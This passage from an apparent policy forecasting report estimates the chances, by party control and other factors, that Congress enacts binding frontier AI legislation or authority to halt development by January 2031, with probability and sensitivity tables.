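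Doubling the 2027–2028 estimate goes well beyond the average effect of party control. If divided government reduces landmark laws by 30%, as Howell and colleagues found, removing it would raise a 20% chance to only 29%. A larger increase makes sense here because the main obstacle before 2029 is one president's opposition, and the bills Edwards and colleagues studied nearly always failed when the president opposed them. The low estimate is still 20% because Democrats would have other priorities and would probably need Republican votes to end a filibuster.

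The central estimate for a Republican president facing a Democratic chamber is 15%, a little below the figure for Trump's last two years. JD Vance, the most likely nominee, has been hostile to AI safety rules, and Democrats would probably have fewer seats than they do now. The estimate rises to 20% for a unified Republican government because Republicans might accept modest duties to win Democratic votes for preemption, as Congress did with commercial email in 2003. It is 30% for a Democratic president without full control of Congress.

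| Government | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, unified | 0.54 × 0.20 = 10.8% | 0.54 × 0.40 = 21.6% | 0.54 × 0.60 = 32.4% |
| Democratic president, divided | 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.9% | 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8% | 0.06 × 0.50 = 3.0% |
| Republican, unified | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% | 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% | 0.04 × 0.35 = 1.4% |
| Republican president, divided | 0.36 × 0.05 = 1.8% | 0.36 × 0.15 = 5.4% | 0.36 × 0.30 = 10.8% |
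| **Total, any binding statute** | **14%** | **30%** | **48%** |

The central estimate for authority to halt is 15% under unified Democratic control. Both leading House bills from July 2026 included this power, but Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that even a Democratic president might resist it. The estimates are lower under Republican governments, but still above zero because Ted Cruz is willing to negotiate.

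| Government | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, unified | 0.54 × 0.05 = 2.7% | 0.54 × 0.15 = 8.1% | 0.54 × 0.35 = 18.9% |
| Democratic president, divided | 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.12% | 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.5% | 0.06 × 0.20 = 1.2% |
| Republican, unified | 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.04% | 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.1% | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% |
| Republican president, divided | 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.36% | 0.36 × 0.04 = 1.4% | 0.36 × 0.12 = 4.3% |
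| **Total, authority to halt** | **3%** | **10%** | **25%** |

Together, the 20% and 30% chances give a 44% chance that Congress acts by January 2031 (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). They don't add up to 50% because the 30% applies only to the 80% of cases in which Congress has not already acted.

The simplest way to combine the estimates for all three Congresses is to multiply their chances of failure and subtract the product from one. The next table uses less rounded figures and includes the few weeks left in the old Congress.

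| By January 3, 2031 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding statute | 1 − 0.998 × 0.949 × 0.861 = 18% | 1 − 0.990 × 0.804 × 0.704 = 44% | 1 − 0.970 × 0.563 × 0.524 = 71% |
| Authority to halt | 1 − 0.999 × 0.993 × 0.968 = 4% | 1 − 0.998 × 0.946 × 0.899 = 15% | 1 − 0.990 × 0.804 × 0.752 = 40% |

The low and high columns set all inputs to their lowest or highest values at once, so the range between them is wider than a normal margin of error. Both extremes are still possible because one cause, such as a change in Trump's position, could push many inputs in the same direction.

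### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for a binding statute in 2027–2028 and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators keep the duty in a must-pass bill | 13% | 31% | 18 points |
| Senate passes the same text | 15% | 26% | 11 points |
| Trump signs | 16% | 22% | 6 points |
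| House passes a bill | 18% | 21% | 3 points |
| Congress overrides a veto | 19% | 20% | 1 point |
| The must-pass bill becomes law | 19% | 20% | 1 point |

The must-pass input matters most to the estimate, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest, because nobody has a complete count of the regulatory duties that sponsors have tried to attach to must-pass bills. The defense bill now before Congress will add one more case.

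The table understates Trump's importance because it varies only the chance that he signs a finished bill. His position also affects how Republican senators vote and whether negotiators keep the duty in a must-pass bill. The next table varies all three probabilities together. If he endorses a bill, the table uses 45% for the Senate vote, 95% for his signature and 35% for keeping the duty. If he campaigns against it, the values are 10%, 10% and 5%.

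| Trump's position | Signed | Over a veto | Must-pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a bill | 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 34.2% | 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.1% | 0.657 × 0.35 × 0.95 = 21.8% | 56% |
| Campaigns against it | 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.8% | 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.5% | 0.987 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.7% | 6% |

The central estimate of 20% therefore corresponds to about a 27% chance that Trump endorses a bill (0.27 × 0.56 + 0.73 × 0.06 = 0.195). If an endorsement is as likely as not, the probability of a statute rises to about 31%.

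The chance of a major AI incident is another such input. The central estimate is roughly consistent with a 20% chance of an incident with visible victims, a 45% chance of a statute if one occurs, and a 13% chance of a statute if none does. Doubling the chance of an incident would raise the overall chance of a statute to 26%.

For 2029–2030, what a unified Democratic government would do matters more than modest changes in the odds of electing one.

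| Input changed | Range tried | Resulting chance of a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a statute under unified Democratic control | 20% to 60% | 19% to 40% |
| Chance of a statute under a Republican president and divided government | 5% to 30% | 26% to 35% |
| Chance that a Democrat wins the presidency | 50% to 70% | 27% to 32% |

A ten-point change in the presidential odds changes the result by only two or three points, partly because a Republican president might also sign a law. Evidence that Democratic leaders would put frontier AI near the top of their 2029 agenda would change it much more.
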